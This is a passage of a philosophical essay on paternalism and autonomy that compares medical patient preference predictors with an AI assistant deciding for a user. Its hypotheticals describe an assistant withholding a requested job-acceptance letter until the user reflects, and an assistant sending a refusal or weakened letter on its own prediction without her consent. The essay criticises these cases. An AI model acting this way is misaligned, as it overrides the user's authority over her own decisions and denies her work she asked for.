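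Suppose the woman with the job offer says, "Please just write the letter," and the assistant replies that it will do so once she has talked through what the move would mean for her father. The assistant is withholding the letter to make her reflect. This overrides her decision not to discuss the move, even though the assistant hasn't predicted her wish or chosen for her. She may already have discussed it at length with her partner. In the survey about a resignation letter, roughly a third of the people who answered consistently preferred that the assistant write the letter without a discussion first.

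The assistant's motive affects whether asking is paternalistic. If it asks "Which Portland?" because it needs the answer to book the right flight, it isn't being paternalistic, even if the user finds the question annoying. But making her reflect because reflection is good for her is paternalistic, however gently the assistant asks.

Sunstein often prefers what he calls *simplified active choosing*, in which people can either choose for themselves or accept a default. Before writing a letter, the assistant could ask, "Do you want to talk this through, or shall I write it?" Sunstein admits that even this may override a wish not to be asked anything. Calling that paternalism seems to stretch the term too far to be useful, since almost any question could then qualify. In practice, a question the user can dismiss in two words is very different from making her answer before she can have the letter.

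He also accepts that requiring a choice is sometimes right, particularly when people need to learn or to develop their own preferences and choosing for themselves doesn't make mistakes more likely. A career counselor might reasonably refuse to pick a profession for a student, but the woman only asked for a letter.

Sunstein's argument therefore weakens the third premise, since asking returns the judgment to the user only if she can decline the question. But the argument doesn't support acting on a prediction of her considered wish unless she has agreed to that. Someone who delegates a choice has chosen who will make it and usually has some idea how. The woman who received a weakened letter hadn't chosen who would decide and had no idea how the decision would be made.

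### Do predictors respect a patient's autonomy?

Philosophers have debated the ethics of prediction most thoroughly in the case of patients who can't be asked. One objection is that a prediction can be correct but rest on reasons the patient would reject. The philosopher Stephen John gives the example of Jane, an elderly, observant Catholic. Her age and religion may both help predict what treatment she would want. Jane might regard her faith as a reason to choose a treatment but reject her age as one. In John's view, a prediction based on her age doesn't fully respect her as someone who chooses for reasons, even if she would have chosen the same treatment.

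Defenders of the PPP, including one of its designers, reply that this confuses evidence with reasons. Being born in the Midwest might be evidence that someone would refuse aggressive treatment, perhaps because people there are more reluctant to burden others. The PPP can use that evidence without anyone having to think that a birthplace is a reason to refuse treatment. They add that the treatment becomes part of the patient's life, but the reasoning someone else used to choose it does not.

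The defenders illustrate this with an unconscious patient who had not wanted anyone to consider her birthplace when making decisions for her. The predictor has a 75% chance of correctly predicting the treatment she would want if it uses her birthplace, and 55% if it doesn't. They say using it would better respect her autonomy because she would be more likely to receive that treatment. It would still go against her wishes about how others decide for her, but they count that as a separate consideration. Someone who thinks autonomy includes control over how others decide won't accept that separation.

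They also imagine a game show in which a woman wins a million dollars for her husband if she correctly guesses all his treatment preferences. He would surely want her to use whatever method works best. But the example can't show that reasons are unimportant in general, because the game rewards only correct answers.

Another objection compares predictors to statistical evidence in court. Suppose a blue bus kills a man, and one company owns 99% of the blue buses in town. Many legal scholars think a court shouldn't hold the company liable on that figure alone, because that would ignore what the company actually did. Nathaniel Sharadin argues that predicting a patient's wishes from her demographic group similarly treats her as if the group determined her choice. The PPP's defenders answer that a court presumes the company isn't liable, whereas doctors would use the PPP only where neither treatment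 is the default. They add that doctors would also consider any evidence from the family.

This is a good reply for a patient who has left no instructions, but a much weaker one for a user who has just asked for an acceptance letter. Her request provides a default that the medical case lacks, and statistics about people like her aren't enough to override it.

Marco Annoni, as summarized by Marchegiani, makes a broader objection that autonomy involves taking part in a decision, so an accurate prediction isn't enough. Earp and colleagues accept this, but respond that a P4 would draw on the patient's own recorded words and behavior and so stay connected to her values. That might make the prediction more personal, but it doesn't make her a participant, because she wrote things like emails for other purposes and may never have imagined anyone using them this way.

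### What patients and relatives want

Shalowitz and colleagues asked in 2007 whether patients care more about who makes decisions for them or about what the decisions are. The surveys since then mostly favor getting the decision right. In the largest survey of patients on the PPP, nearly 80% wanted doctors or families to use it if it made predictions more accurate:

- 54% wanted their families to receive the prediction.
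- 18% wanted doctors to follow it unless the family objected.
- 7% wanted doctors to follow it even if the family objected.
- 15% didn't want anyone to use it.

Many patients want their families involved because they believe their families know what they would want. Only 21.8% gave priority to involving relatives who didn't know their wishes, but for those patients the family's role matters more than accuracy.

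Relatives see it differently in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, which reports interviews with 26 people who had made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. Twenty-one supported using a predictor if it improved accuracy. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would have chosen. A major theme was that relatives, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made, including whether to use a predictor. The proportions are rough because the group was small and doctors had suggested the participants. But the disagreement matters because patients may expect relatives to follow their wishes, while relatives believe they have authority of their own.

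These results don't show whether people would give up decisions they can still make, because the patients were choosing between relatives, doctors and software to decide for them once they no longer could. Someone can want an accurate predictor to make decisions for her if she is in a coma and still be furious if it answers a job offer for her while she is well.

### Why it matters that the person can answer

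In medicine, patients who can make their own decisions do so. If a patient can't, the wishes she expressed in advance outrank inferences about what she would have wanted. Funer and Hempeler count a predictor's output among these inferences, however accurate it is.

One reason for this order is that a patient's own statement is usually better evidence of her wishes than an inference from other facts. This reason could weaken as predictors improve. The other reason doesn't depend on accuracy. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who say that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". A patient who signs one gives information about what she would choose, but she also makes a decision that others then have a duty to follow.

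Job offers work in the same way. An employer might be 99% sure that a candidate will accept, and might be right, but it can't put her on the payroll until she does, because only her acceptance creates an agreement.

Earp and colleagues agree that a recent directive covering the patient's exact situation would be ideal, but they point out that decades of campaigns have persuaded few people to write one. They also cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead makes care more likely to match patients' goals. These are strong practical reasons to develop predictors for patients who never left instructions, but they don't apply to an assistant that can ask its user.

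Asking a person gives her the chance to change her mind. Emanuel and Emanuel describe a 65-year-old woman with leukemia who had clearly decided against more chemotherapy if the disease returned. When it returned a few months before the birth of her first grandchild, she was no longer sure. Someone predicting her choice from everything she had said before would probably conclude that she would refuse. Emanuel and Emanuel recommend the interpretive approach because she needs help working out how her earlier decision fits with a new reason to live longer.

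### Two values of deciding for oneself

People have two reasons to value making their own decisions. First, they usually know more about their lives than anyone else does, so their choices tend to suit them better. Second, deciding makes the choice their own. Schwan, a philosopher who writes about patients' capacity to make decisions, uses the terms *authenticity* for a choice that fits a person's commitments and *sovereignty* for her control over decisions that are hers to make.

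If a predictor were always right about what the woman would choose after careful thought, the letter would be fully authentic. Asking her would take up her time without bringing the letter any closer to her considered wish. Anyone who objects to prediction only because it makes mistakes would then have no reason to object.

But even a perfect predictor could leave her with no sovereignty over the decision. Suppose it correctly foresees that she will decline the job and sends the refusal on Tuesday, while she is still thinking. She would have sent the same letter on Friday, but when her partner asks why she turned the job down, she can only say that she would have done so anyway. She also lost three days in which the decision would still have been hers.

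Doctors who care about different kinds of autonomy may therefore disagree about predictors even if they agree about the technology. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, suggests this as one explanation for the wide range of views it found. A doctor who thinks of autonomy as sovereignty would find a predictor useless because it doesn't help the patient form or express a decision. The researchers note that a relative who decides for the patient doesn't do this either. But if the doctor thinks of autonomy as authenticity, a good predictor could help, at least for patients whose preferences are typical of their group.

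This also explains why prediction is much easier to defend for a patient in a coma. She can't exercise sovereignty over her treatment now, so if she left no instructions, using a predictor takes none of it away and may bring her treatment closer to what she would have wanted. Acting on a prediction about a conscious user takes away sovereignty that the user could still exercise.

How much is lost depends on the decision. Few people care about choosing their own fonts, and many would gladly let an assistant pick their seat on every flight. They may care a great deal about deciding for themselves whom to marry, where to live or when to stop treatment. They may care most when careful reflection could reasonably lead either way. The predictor then has no single considered wish to match, and the woman is partly settling what kind of life she will have when she decides.

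A perfect predictor could still be useful to her as an adviser. It could tell her that, left alone, she would probably turn the job down because of her father, and she could ask herself whether she agrees. She might adopt the prediction too readily, as some people did when an AI described their values to them. But the letter would not have been written yet, so she could still take the job after reading the prediction.
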